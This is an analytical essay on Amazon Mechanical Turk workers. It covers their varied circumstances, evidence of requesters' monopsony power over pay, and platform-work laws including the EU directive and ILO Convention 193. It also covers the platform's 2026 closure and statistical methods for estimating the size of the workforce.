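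### The lives Turkers described

Turkers rarely talked about themselves in the early replies to these threads, but as a discussion grew longer, a few began to explain why they turked. This again suggests that they objected less to telling their stories than to the terms on which strangers asked for them.

Illness and disability came up often. One Turker was not healthy enough for a "real" job, but could turk from home with as many breaks as necessary. Another was physically unable to go out to work but was not officially disabled, because that required a doctor and the Turker had no health insurance to pay for one. "I turk to survive," this Turker wrote. Others described themselves as autistic or socially anxious. A mother of three had a degree but could not work outside the home because two of her children had significant special needs.

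Other Turkers wrote about earning money they could do without. One made around $10 an hour and spent it on bubble tea and Christmas presents. Another turked in a coffee shop during a daughter's volleyball practice, and a third had bought an expensive camera. In one family, turking added $400 to $600 a month, nearly as much as a previous job had paid, and left much more time at home.

Turkers' views of the work also varied, and not only with how much they needed the money. Some did not consider it a job, but others did, including one who compared learning a requester's preferences to being trained by a boss. Skill made a large difference to earnings, according to a Turker who wrote that one person might make $4 a day while another, who understood the platform or used scripts, made $40 in the same time. Ipeirotis had suggested the same tenfold gap, but neither of them measured it.

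The best-paid Turkers may hardly appear in these threads. One poster claimed that most high earners stayed away from r/mturk because they were busy making $100 or more a day and thought the people there were fools. Du and Lease accept that this is possible and that they missed Turkers who used other forums or none. They do not report where the posters lived, so the threads offer little evidence of how workers in India, the second-largest group, felt about publicity.

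Other accounts show further variety among workers. *Living as a Turker*, published by Notes from Below, recounts how a woman started when the coal mines in her area were closing and her former husband had wrecked her finances. She spent two or three of her first days on transcription HITs that looked well paid but were not. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) describes both nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums when the platform closed in 2026.

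### From many lives to no single policy

Du and Lease do not set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who speaks or designs for Turkers has to know how they live and what they want.
2. Turkers differed so much in health, income, skill and ambition that a few of them could not stand in for the rest.
3. Many refused to talk to outsiders, so outsiders heard from only a few.
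4. Exposing them to more attention could cause them stress or disrupt their work, and many said they did not want it.
5. An image, tool or policy based on those few accounts will therefore suit some Turkers badly, and may anger or harm them.

Du and Lease conclude that it is hard to support such a workforce with any "one-size-fits-all" measure, whether software or regulation. They do not say it is impossible, and they end with questions about method rather than a proposal. Their evidence is strongest on images, because they watched Turkers react to portrayals of themselves. They did not ask Turkers to react to any tool or rule. Their conclusion about policy is therefore inferred from the finding that no single picture fits Turkers, and nothing in the threads supports it directly.

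This conclusion also suits Amazon, which had no reason to welcome stories about exploitation. The paper discloses that Lease was supported as an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics who work with the company while keeping their university posts, and states that the opinions are the authors' own. Lease had also shown concern for workers' pay, having earlier co-written a paper on software to help crowd workers earn a minimum wage. His connection to Amazon is a reason to look carefully at how Du and Lease chose and framed the quotations, but not to doubt that Turkers held these views, since they wrote the comments themselves on a public forum.

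### What a varied workforce could agree on

People with different motives can benefit from the same rule. A minimum wage protects both a student saving for a holiday and a single parent paying rent. If a requester had rejected their good work, the Turker in the coffee shop and the one who turked to survive would both have lost their pay, though the second might have had to go without a meal rather than a treat.

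There is plenty of evidence that Turkers shared this complaint. It was behind many of the comments McInnis and colleagues analysed. During the research for *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020), an unrelated study that hired Turkers, one participant emailed the researchers to say how serious rejections were. Another wrote that Mechanical Turk was their only income and that a rejection would reduce their chance of getting better-paid surveys. In 2022 Turkopticon, a review site that had also become a campaigning group, petitioned against mass rejections. Turkopticon also put the lack of accountability and redress first in a statement of the problems workers had in common.

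Turkers also agreed on some of what made a good requester. In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014) studied a different forum, Turker Nation, and found its members working out together which requesters and jobs were worth their time. In the 2023 survey, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, workers said clear tasks were a major sign of a responsible requester, and many would refuse tasks that paid below a certain amount. A requester could act on both points without knowing each worker's circumstances or motives.

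Turkers disagreed about where that level should be. The bubble-tea buyer refused low-paid HITs. A full-time Turker named Costello, described in P2P Foundation's *Mechanical Turk*, thought 60 cents an hour "more undignified than begging" but began to waver at $2. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014), which drew on more than 60 hours of reading Turker Nation and another forum, reported that experienced members resented newcomers who worked for low-paying requesters, much as union members resent strike-breakers.

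A pay floor would have affected these groups differently. Ipeirotis thought Amazon could ban tasks that obviously paid very little, and as a rule of thumb he doubted that anyone could earn the minimum wage on HITs worth less than five cents. Such a ban would not have affected Turkers who already avoided those HITs, but it might have taken work from the woman who earned $5 a day while watching videos, unless requesters responded by raising their rates. Very high pay also caused trouble, according to the 2023 survey, because it attracted spammers and careful workers had to rush to reach the HITs before them.

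Even rejection was complicated. One Turker on r/mturk had stopped arguing with people who complained, and was content that there would be more work for those who read the instructions. Du and Lease contrast this attitude with the outrage in the press over unfair rejection. But the comment was aimed at people who did not read carefully, and its writer could still have been furious at losing pay for good work. Turkers could agree that requesters should not reject good work and still disagree about whose work was good. A rule requiring requesters to give a proper reason for a rejection and allow an appeal would not have depended on Turkers settling that disagreement first.

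Du and Lease's argument is a good reason not to present one Turker's life as typical, and to find out who would lose before changing pay or access to tasks. It is a much weaker objection to rules about how requesters treat submitted work, since most Turkers could have wanted such rules, though for different reasons.

### Turkers who chose to speak

Some Turkers also sought publicity when they had a particular grievance. Turkopticon told 404 Media, a technology news site, that Amazon had locked workers out of their accounts, in some cases with money still inside. About 30 had contacted the group. Unlike most Turkers, they had little left to protect by keeping quiet, because they had already lost access to their HITs. Most of them also didn't need to talk to a reporter, because Krystal Kauffman, a lead organiser at Turkopticon, could describe the problem for them.

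Kauffman did not share the forum's dislike of attention. In September 2026, as the platform was about to close, she wrote in Tech Policy Press (2026) that the people whose labour had made automation possible were "the least visible in the system". She meant this as a criticism, whereas many posters on r/mturk had seen their obscurity as protection. The following month Krista Pawloski, who had begun turking in 2008 while on maternity leave, wrote about the closure in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times. By then no article could drive requesters from Mechanical Turk or bring in new competitors, but Kauffman had been speaking to reporters while workers still had HITs to lose. Neither she nor the posters who sent reporters away had a mandate from Turkers as a whole.

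## The case that the obstacle is power rather than design

People who think power is the main obstacle accept that requesters seldom saw crowd workers and that the workers varied widely, but they doubt that better knowledge of workers would have changed much. A requester could know exactly how long a Turker spent looking for work and still offer her three cents, and Amazon's staff could read every complaint on the forums and leave the rules unchanged.

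Irani and Silberman moved towards this view because of what happened to Turkopticon, which they had built to make workers' problems visible. By 2016, they were asking how they had ended up helping to hide the workers again.

### Designers as rescuers

Turkopticon attracted 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015. Turkers who followed the coverage noticed that the articles told much the same story, in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop and other technologists, the makers of Turkopticon, had arrived to fix it. One headline called the site "Union 2.0". A Turker objected on a forum that this made Turkers look like dopes. Irani and Silberman call the pattern the "design savior complex", after criticism of white saviours in overseas development.

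The story also gave the credit to the wrong people. Turkers wrote the reviews, without which Turkopticon would have been worthless, and they ran forums and built their own tools. When a start-up offered to buy the site, Irani and Silberman refused because they believed much of its value was not theirs to sell. They also thought the articles made low pay easier to justify by presenting turking as menial, and some of the coverage attracted requesters looking for cheap labour.

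Irani and Silberman think that showing how skilled Turkers are would not be a sufficient remedy. They ask readers to picture a Turker translating English phrases into Italian for a start-up. Her parents may feed and house her, and she translates well partly because she loves Italian poetry. The start-up pays by the phrase and need not know anything about good translation or what it costs to support a translator. It can then tell investors that it has nearly automated translation, and they may value it as a software company.

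Irani and Silberman call this "salvage accumulation", the anthropologist Anna Tsing's term for making money from things that developed outside the business. Here those things are a family's support and years of reading. If Irani and Silberman are right, the start-up gains by not having to think about where the skill came from, and learning that its translator is talented gives it no reason to pay her more.

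The example is hypothetical, and Irani and Silberman do not measure how much any company gained in this way. Most employers benefit from schooling and family support they did not pay for, but in an ordinary job a skilled worker can often get better pay by threatening to leave. Whether Turkers could do the same depends on what happened to requesters who paid badly.

### How little a requester could pay

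Economists measure a requester's power over pay by the elasticity of labour supply to that requester, which is the percentage change in the amount of work it gets when it changes its pay by one per cent. If a requester cuts pay by 10 per cent and loses almost all its workers, the elasticity is very high and the requester has to pay the going rate. If it loses only 1 per cent of its work, the elasticity is 0.1 and the requester has a great deal of monopsony power, which is the ability to pay less than a competitive wage because few workers leave when pay falls.

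The elasticity also determines how far below the value of the work a profit-seeking requester will set its pay. Say that one more label is worth p to the requester (economists call this the marginal product), that it pays everyone the same wage w per label, and that it gets L(w) labels at that wage. Its profit is (p − w) × L(w). A small rise in pay brings in extra labels, but the requester must also pay more for all the labels it would have got anyway. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, which is where (p − w) × e = w, with e as the elasticity. Rearranged, this gives:

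w = p × e / (1 + e)

For a label worth 10 cents, the best wage for the requester is 9 cents if the elasticity is 9, 5 cents if it is 1, and about 0.9 cents if it is 0.1.

A simple example shows why the last figure is so low. Suppose a requester gets 1,000 labels at 2 cents each, for $20. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the pay would bring in only about 72 more labels and raise the bill to nearly $43. Each extra label would cost about 32 cents but be worth only 10 cents. On these numbers, the requester would lose money by raising pay and would do better to cut it.

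In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), Dube, Jacobs and two colleagues, including Siddharth Suri, who also co-wrote the book on ghost work, estimated the elasticity for Mechanical Turk. They first used records of about 645,000 batches of HITs posted from January 2014 until August 2017, when Amazon blocked the program collecting the records. They measured how long each batch stayed on the site before workers took all of it. If Turkers cared a lot about pay, better-paid batches should have gone faster.

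In a simple comparison, better-paid batches if anything stayed on the site longer, probably because their tasks were longer or harder. Dube and colleagues therefore trained machine-learning models to predict each batch's pay and its time on the site from its title, description, time limit and other features. They then compared how far actual pay and time differed from the predictions. Batches that paid 10 per cent more than predicted left the site less than 1 per cent faster, which implies an elasticity of about 0.08.

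They then reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In three of these, the researchers posted a HIT asking workers whether they wanted to hear about future tasks, split those who said yes into groups, and showed each group the same new HIT at a different price. Workers could not see the other groups' prices. In one of the three, the task was to mark a product review as positive or negative, and each group had 600 workers. At 3 cents, 357 accepted; at 4 cents, 351; and at 5 cents, 371. Raising the pay by two-thirds brought in 4 per cent more workers. In another, the task was to think of uses for a brick. Sixty-eight out of 131 workers did it for no pay, compared with 82 out of 118 for 25 cents.

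The other two experiments offered a random pay rate for more work to people who had just finished a task. Across all five experiments, the estimated elasticities ranged from about 0.05 to 0.23, averaging 0.14 when weighted by precision. People who turked for more than ten hours and mainly for money were also not very sensitive to pay, with elasticities of about 0.19 and 0.12 in the two experiments that identified them.

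An elasticity of 0.14 would put pay at about 12 per cent of what the work was worth. Dube and colleagues use a slightly fuller formula, which adds the effect of pay on whether workers start a batch to its effect on whether they continue, and conclude that workers got less than 20 per cent of what they produced. The published version, also called *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020), kept the estimate of around 0.1.

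There are several reasons not to take the 20 per cent literally:

- It assumes that requesters used all the power they had, as Dube and colleagues acknowledge. Some academics followed pay guidelines and plainly did not.
- The features they gave their models included how fast workers filled each batch, which is very close to what they were trying to explain. This may have removed some of the effect of pay and made the elasticity look too low.
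- The experiments avoid that problem but are imprecise. Two of the three that recruited workers to a new HIT could not rule out an elasticity of zero, and everyone in them had already said they wanted more work.
- All five tested reactions to a single offer. Turkers who learned over months that a requester paid badly, and told one another, might have deserted it in larger numbers.

Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. An earlier study, which Dube and colleagues left out because it inferred the elasticity indirectly, arrived at 0.34. That would give workers a quarter of the value of their work, and even an elasticity of 0.5 would give them only a third.

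It is less clear why Turkers did not leave low-paying requesters, since other tasks were a click away. Dube and colleagues suspect that workers had different tastes in tasks and found it hard to tell which ones were worth doing. The site let them sort HITs by reward but not by hourly wage, a problem that Dube and colleagues thought "could be easily remedied". Power and design are hard to separate here, because a better list could have reduced requesters' power. But Amazon controlled the list, and Dube and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that it may have had little reason to improve it. Amazon faced few serious competitors, and requesters may have been more willing than workers to leave.

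### Contractors in law

Despite requesters' power over Turkers, Amazon's agreement classified Turkers as independent contractors, a status meant for people who run their own businesses. As Irani and Silberman note, this left them without a right to the minimum wage or other employment benefits in the United States. The usual justification for denying contractors these protections is that they can look after themselves, since they choose their clients and set their prices. Turkers could choose their clients and hours, but requesters set the price.

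A contract does not always settle whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. American courts did not treat the word "contractor" as decisive in the 1985 *DialAmerica* case, and OnLabor, a blog about labour law, reports that courts around the world have corrected most of the misclassification that platform workers have brought before them in recent years.

Microwork is a harder case than delivery, partly because it is unclear who the employer would be. A courier typically gets jobs, prices and penalties from one app. A Turker might work for twenty requesters in a day, for a few minutes each. The requesters set the pay and could reject her work, while Amazon ran the payment system, tracked her approval rate and could suspend her account. Together they did much of what an employer does, but each could say the other was responsible.

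Turkers also could not easily make up for weak legal rights by bargaining together. Irani and Silberman report that some opposed unions because they thought a union would take decisions away from individual workers, while others already regarded the forum Turker Nation as an informal union.

### A minimum wage on another platform

If requesters were as powerful as Dube and colleagues estimate, a pay floor need not eliminate much work. A requester that pays 1 cent for a label worth 10 cents to it would still profit if the law made it pay 5. In a competitive market, where pay is already close to what the work is worth, the same floor would eliminate many jobs.

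No one seems to have tried this on Mechanical Turk, but an online marketplace for hourly work such as programming, graphic design and data entry has run such a test. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) reports that the platform randomly assigned 159,656 job openings to have either no minimum wage, as about three-quarters did, or a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Workers proposed their own hourly rate when they applied, and if it was below an opening's minimum, the platform told them to raise it. The platform told neither employers nor workers about the experiment.

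The minimums raised the wages of hired workers, and hiring fell only slightly. Hours fell much more, by as much as 30 per cent in some groups of openings likely to pay low wages. Employers facing a minimum also chose more productive workers, judging by the workers' past earnings, past wages and usual rates. These workers finish sooner, and Horton calculates that hiring them could explain about half of the fall in hours.

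The platform then introduced a minimum wage for everyone. Workers who had been charging less than the minimum raised their rates, and their chances of getting hired dropped substantially, but they kept applying about as often as before. Horton (2025), in the published version of *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, also reports that employers posted far fewer of the jobs that the minimum was likely to affect.

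The floor therefore harmed some workers, mainly those with the least to offer employers. Horton thinks monopsony is an implausible description of the labour market in general. His results do not show that Dube and colleagues are wrong about Mechanical Turk, because the two markets worked differently. Employers in his study read applications and chose whom to hire, whereas on Mechanical Turk any worker who met the requirements could take a HIT. But a requester facing higher prices could have demanded a higher approval rate, which would have shut out newcomers in much the same way.

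An hourly floor would also have been awkward to apply to piecework, because someone would have had to time each HIT and decide whether to count the unpaid minutes that Toxtli and colleagues measured.

The experiment may be most telling for how easy it was to set up. The form had always rejected bids of zero, and the platform raised that minimum. Outsiders had spent years building tools to help Turkers avoid bad pay, but the owner of this market banned it by changing a number, a design change that only the platform could make.

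### Two new laws and their borders

Governments can also require platforms to make such changes. In October 2024 the European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive, after nearly three years of negotiation. No government voted against it, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a Thoughts of European blog post about the delays that followed. The directive's central rule presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also gives workers the right to information about the software that manages them and to human review of significant decisions.

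Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported a final count of four, and unions feared that some of the other states would take the opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws.

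The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) points out that the directive covers microwork platforms. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it applies to work done inside the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, and platforms must declare work, including cross-border work, in the country where people do it. A Turker in Lisbon labelling pictures for a company in Texas could therefore have used the directive, had Portugal passed its law and Mechanical Turk stayed open, but a Turker in Hyderabad doing the same work for a company in Berlin could not. Most Turkers lived in the United States or India, so the directive would not have covered them. Amazon might also have argued that it did not direct the work, since requesters set the pay and judged the results.

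A treaty can reach further. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention No. 193, the first international labour standard devoted to platform work, at the International Labour Conference, its annual meeting of governments, employers and unions. The vote was 406 to 8, but the United States was among those against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a summary from a law firm that represents employers.

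The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both online and location-based work, whatever the worker's employment status. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads its definition of a platform as excluding simple noticeboards that do nothing to organise the work. Mechanical Turk handled payments, kept ratings and controlled access to tasks, so it would very probably have counted as a platform.

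Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that employees on platforms earn at least the minimum wage, but they need only "give consideration" to doing the same for the self-employed. A Turker still legally classed as a contractor would therefore have had no guaranteed minimum wage.

The convention might have done more about rejection. If an automated decision seriously harms workers' access to work, platforms must give a written explanation to those who ask. They must also offer a review, "as appropriate", if the decision leaves money due to workers unpaid or closes their account, and a human must be involved at some point. These rules might not have helped a worker after a requester's software rejected 50 of their HITs overnight, because the software belonged to the requester rather than the platform, and Amazon could have argued that no money was due for rejected work. If a requester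 rejected the work by hand, these rules would not apply at all, and the worker would have to rely on a more general promise of "easy access" to a fair way of settling disputes.

Borders are a further problem. A country that ratifies the convention must apply it to platforms operating and people working in its territory, so India could protect Turkers in India even if the United States never ratified it. But the convention says only that the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern its terms, and it allows exceptions that take account of the contract. De Stefano warns that platforms can write contracts that send disputes to distant courts under foreign law, and that few claims are large enough to be worth pursuing there.

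De Stefano argues that the promise of easy access to a remedy should override such contracts. This reading is reasonable, but courts need not adopt it. He tends to settle doubtful wording in workers' favour. He helped the workers' side during the negotiations and had earlier drafted a proposed convention for the international trade union federation.

The convention will come into force 12 months after two countries ratify it, in June 2027 at the earliest, so neither law came in time for most Turkers.

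### One rule for many kinds of worker

Du and Lease's objection, that no single measure can suit such a varied workforce, applies to laws as much as to software. The convention's drafters tried to allow for this variety by giving everyone certain basic rights while letting governments adjust some duties to a worker's employment status. De Stefano stresses that governments may use status to adapt protection against accidents and illness, for example, but not to take it away. Governments can also exempt "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. These exemptions are a risk for microworkers, who often have no organisation for a government to consult.

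Silberman's *Human-centered computing and the future of work*, a summary of his dissertation on Mechanical Turk from 2008 to 2015, distinguishes casual Turkers from professionals who relied on the income for basic needs. The professionals were a fairly small share of the workforce but did most of the work. Silberman thinks platforms should treat them as "first-class stakeholders" and give them formal ways to influence how the market runs.

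The objection is strongest on pay. In Horton's experiment, a wage floor helped some workers at the expense of those who had been charging least. On a global platform, a floor set at each worker's national minimum wage would also make workers from some countries much cheaper to hire than others. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could already restrict HITs by country, so they could have moved tasks to wherever the floor was lowest. A single worldwide floor would avoid that, but if it were high enough to matter to workers in Ohio, requesters might drop Indian workers whom they had hired mainly because they were cheap.

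### The closure

Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk shows how much of the market it controlled. On 30 July 2026 it stopped accepting new customers, and some workers on Reddit correctly guessed that the site would close. In late August Amazon announced in a banner on the site that it had decided to close it on 30 September "following an assessment". The Next Web reported that Amazon gave no other reason.

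Krystal Kauffman, the Turkopticon organiser, wrote in Tech Policy Press that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner. News outlets reported the story on 25 August, and most of the workers she came across heard about it from one another, through forums and online groups. Two days later, Amazon sent a bulk email thanking workers for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and asking them to update their payment details. Workers then had about a month left to find other work.

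Amazon had heard workers' views. Kauffman recalls that organisers had met Mechanical Turk's staff to pass on complaints and suggest solutions. The main point of the argument from power is that Amazon could listen to workers and still decide alone. Requesters had no say either. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, said that insurance and travel companies were scrambling to find a replacement.

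Amazon also set the rules for closing the site. According to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), workers could not submit work after 30 September, but requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject what they had already received. Any work they did not review was approved automatically. Workers also had until 30 October to check how Amazon would pay them. On 12 November, almost two weeks after that deadline, Amazon extended it to 30 November.

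The closure is weaker evidence about pay. Any company can shut a service it no longer wants, and Mechanical Turk had been losing ground for years. Pawloski said Amazon had put less into improving it and many Turkers had left for rival sites. Some of the work had moved to firms that recruit people for data annotation (labelling, rating or writing the examples used to train machine-learning systems). Some workers had also begun handing their tasks to AI, and a 2023 Swiss study cited by The Next Web found that up to 46 per cent of Turkers were doing so.

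The new laws probably would not have saved the site either. The convention forbids platforms to close a worker's account on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and closing every account at once is not obviously discriminatory or unlawful. In some countries, employees might have had a right to longer notice or redundancy pay, but Turkers were contractors. Pawloski said in August that some people were still turking more or less full time. After 30 September, the approval rates they had spent years protecting could no longer get them any work.

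## How many crowd workers there are and whom a study reaches

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people lost work when Mechanical Turk closed. Amazon's figure of more than 500,000 was for people who had signed up, as Krystal Kauffman specified in Tech Policy Press. It presumably included people who had tried a few HITs years earlier and never come back.

A designer needs to know how many people did some work over a year, because those are the people a new tool or rule could affect. She also needs to know how many are working at a given moment, because that limits how many can answer her survey this afternoon. The second number can be much smaller. If 100,000 people each worked three and a half hours a week, spread evenly over day and night, only about 2,000 would be working at any moment.

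### Counting workers the way ecologists count fish

Researchers estimated the number of active workers with capture–recapture, a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, an ecologist nets some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

On Mechanical Turk, a worker's account number served as the mark. Suppose there are N workers and n₁ of them answer a first survey. If a second survey reaches n₂ workers at random, a fraction n₁/N of them should have answered the first one too, so the expected number of people in both is n₂ × n₁/N. Call the number the researcher actually finds m. Setting m equal to n₁n₂/N and rearranging gives:

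N = n₁n₂ / m

Two surveys of 1,000 people with 100 in both therefore give an estimate of 1,000 × 1,000 / 100, or 10,000 workers.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, used a version of this method that allows for workers joining and leaving. They pooled records from seven laboratories in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, which had run experiments with 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015. They estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three-month period, and that all seven together could reach about 11,800. About 26 per cent of workers dropped out of a laboratory's pool every three months, so half had left after about seven months.

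A pool of 7,300 is only a few times larger than the pool of students who take part in experiments at a typical university. The laboratories also shared it, since 36 per cent of the workers had done HITs for more than one of the seven. Higher pay did not enlarge the pool, and the estimate was lower for the best-paid quarter of HITs (6,200) than for the worst-paid quarter (8,400). The estimate rose with batch size, from 3,400 for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. Both results make sense if the most active workers took new HITs quickly and left few for others.

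### How the busiest workers shrink the estimate

The formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to answer each survey. But a platform might have 20,000 workers, of whom 2,000 are regulars and 18,000 are occasional workers. If each regular has a 40 per cent chance of answering a given survey and each occasional worker has a 1-in-90 chance, a survey would reach about 1,000 people, 800 of them regulars and 200 occasional workers.

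A second survey also reaches 1,000 workers. Both surveys will include about 320 of the same regulars (2,000 × 0.4 × 0.4) but only about two of the same occasional workers (18,000 × 1/90 × 1/90). With 322 people in both, the formula gives about 3,100 workers, less than a sixth of the true number, because it mostly counts the regulars.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, show that the estimate is too low by a factor of 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a worker's propensity to take part, E(a) is its average and Var(a) is its variance, a measure of how much it differs between workers. If all workers have the same propensity, the variance is zero and the estimate is right. In the example above, the factor is about 6.4.

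Ipeirotis's demographic surveys provided unusually good data for measuring this. Each worker could answer once a month. From 26 March 2015, a new copy went up every 15 minutes, open to one worker and paying five cents for about 30 seconds of work. By the end of July 2017, the surveys had 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered, and in June 2,828 did, of whom 593 had also answered in April. The simple formula gives a workforce of 13,410. When Difallah and colleagues compared periods further apart, the estimate rose because some workers from the earlier period had since left. Allowing for departures, they estimated an average of about 12,000 workers, half of whom left within 404 days. That average is very close to the number Stewart and colleagues had found for their seven laboratories together.

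The responses Difallah and colleagues received could not have come from 12,000 equally willing workers. Each worker would have had about a one-in-four chance of answering in any month, so most would have answered around seven times in 28 months. Instead, far too many people answered only once, and too many answered nearly every month, to fit that pattern. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that let the chance of answering vary from worker to worker. From it they estimated that 78 per cent of workers had never answered. The 39,461 people who had answered were the other 22 per cent, which gives a total of about 178,800 workers.

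Nobody observed most of those 178,800 people, so the figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which does not fit the regulars well. The curve predicts that about 140 people would answer in both of any two months, but 593 answered in both April and June 2015. Two methods with different assumptions gave a lower bound of 97,579 and an estimate of 125,000 to 130,000, so "roughly 100,000 or more" is a fair reading of the total over 28 months. If the workforce stayed the same size and half of it left every 404 days, 178,800 people over the whole period would mean about 72,000 at any one time.

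Difallah and colleagues also calculated that about 2,450 workers were available at any given moment, and Du and Lease, among others, repeat the finding that more than 2,000 were. This number probably reflects how often the survey was posted rather than how many workers were available. Difallah's team multiplied 178,800 by a worker's average chance of appearing in a month's survey responses, which gives roughly the number of people who responded in a month. Their posting schedule limited that number, since one survey every 15 minutes makes 2,880 in 30 days. If they had posted twice as often, the same calculation would probably have given nearly twice as many workers. The number of Turkers at work at a typical moment remains unknown.

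### A few thousand people in nearly half the studies

In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) counted workers rather than estimating their number. They used the records of TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, and found 250,810 workers who had completed at least one HIT through it. In any given year, more than half of the American workers were new. TurkPrime had a commercial interest in showing researchers that the pool was large, but the count is a minimum because it excludes workers who never took a TurkPrime study.

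The various figures for Mechanical Turk differ largely because they cover different people and periods:

| Whom the figure counts | Period | Workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had registered | Up to 2017 | Over 500,000 | Amazon |
| Anyone who did a HIT through TurkPrime | From 2015 to 2019 | 250,810 | Robinson and colleagues |
| Anyone who might have answered a five-cent survey | 28 months | About 178,800 | Difallah and colleagues |
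| Americans who did a HIT through TurkPrime | One year | 80,000 to 85,000 | Robinson and colleagues |
| Americans who did a HIT through TurkPrime | One month | 15,000 to 30,000 | Robinson and colleagues |
| Workers one laboratory could reach | Three months | About 7,300 | Stewart and colleagues |

TurkPrime's records also support Ipeirotis and Silberman's claim that a small group does much of the work. Workers with fewer than 1,000 completed HITs made up 72.4 per cent of the workforce but did 12.3 per cent of the HITs. The most active 5.7 per cent, fewer than 5,000 Americans a year, did 42.2 per cent. These HITs were mainly academic studies, and commercial work such as image labelling may have been divided differently among workers.

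Researchers' recruitment criteria made the concentration worse. Most accepted only workers with a 95 per cent approval rate and at least 100 completed HITs, which excluded the roughly 35 per cent of workers who had completed fewer than 100. Robinson and colleagues instead recruited workers with fewer than 50 completed HITs and report that data quality did not suffer.

### Who answers when a designer asks

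In the imaginary platform above, regulars were a tenth of the workers but gave four-fifths of the answers. Suppose a designer surveys workers about a tool that grabs good HITs as soon as they appear, and 70 per cent of regulars want it but only 30 per cent of occasional workers do. Her survey will show 62 per cent in favour, although only 34 per cent of all workers want the tool. If she builds it, she may help the regulars take HITs from the occasional workers, whom her survey mostly missed.

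The time of day also affects whom a study reaches. Difallah and colleagues found that Americans made up about 45 per cent of their respondents at 10 a.m. Universal Time but about 90 per cent at midnight. A survey posted in the American evening and filled within an hour would have reached hardly anyone in India.

But paid recruitment does not always favour the busiest workers. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, recruited through the channels that freelancers used to find paid work and mostly attracted less experienced people and those short of work. Freelancers with steady, better-paid contracts had little reason to respond, whereas on Mechanical Turk a paid survey was ordinary work and regular workers got to it first. The researchers in Kenya also looked for participants at networking events and shared offices in Nairobi, and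 ended up with a sample of experienced freelancers.

Some researchers limit their claims to the kinds of people they can reach. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026) reports on 1,632 people in Britain who used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The study included only people who had worked on an online platform in the past month, and it cautions against applying the results to less active workers.

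Studying forum posts avoids the problem of who takes a paid survey, but it captures only what members choose to write. Du and Lease's threads, for instance, could not include Turkers who read the forum without posting. Interviewers who recruit on a forum reach an even narrower group, posters who are also willing to talk to a stranger.

A designer could instead recruit a panel and go back to the same people as the work develops, much as the Scandinavian designers did, but a panel of crowd workers soon shrinks. If half of the remaining members leave every 404 days, a panel of 100 will have about 53 members after a year and 29 after two. At the rate Stewart and colleagues found, it would have 30 after a year and 9 after two, though their rate also counts people who stopped doing a laboratory's experiments but kept working on Mechanical Turk. By the time a tool is ready, many of the people who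 asked for it may have gone. Those who remain are probably unusual, since they stayed when most others left.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Statisticians correct lopsided samples by giving some answers more weight. If the designer knows that each regular had a 40 per cent chance of answering and each occasional worker a 1 in 90 chance, she can count each regular's answer as 2.5 people's and each occasional worker's as 90 people's. Her 800 regulars then represent 2,000 workers, and her 200 occasional workers represent 18,000. Support for the tool comes out at the correct figure, 34 per cent.

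This makes her result less precise, because it now depends mostly on 200 people. Her 1,000 answers give only about as much precision as 246 from a random sample, according to a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights).

Difallah and colleagues used their repeated surveys to make such a correction. Indian workers' odds of answering were about 1.46 times those of other workers, so the researchers lowered their estimate of India's share of the workforce from 15–20 per cent to 10–14 per cent.

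Most studies survey people only once, so researchers cannot tell how likely each person was to take part. They can still weight the results by age, sex and country, but on Mechanical Turk this would have done little to correct for uneven activity. In Difallah and colleagues' data, demographic differences explained very little of the variation in how often people answered (a pseudo-R² of 0.029, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so one 35-year-old American woman might have answered every month and another only once in two years.

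Weighting also cannot add people who had no chance of taking part, such as newcomers whom the 100-HIT rule excluded. If the 200 occasional workers who answered differ from the thousands who did not, weighting multiplies the error, because each respondent now counts as 90 workers.

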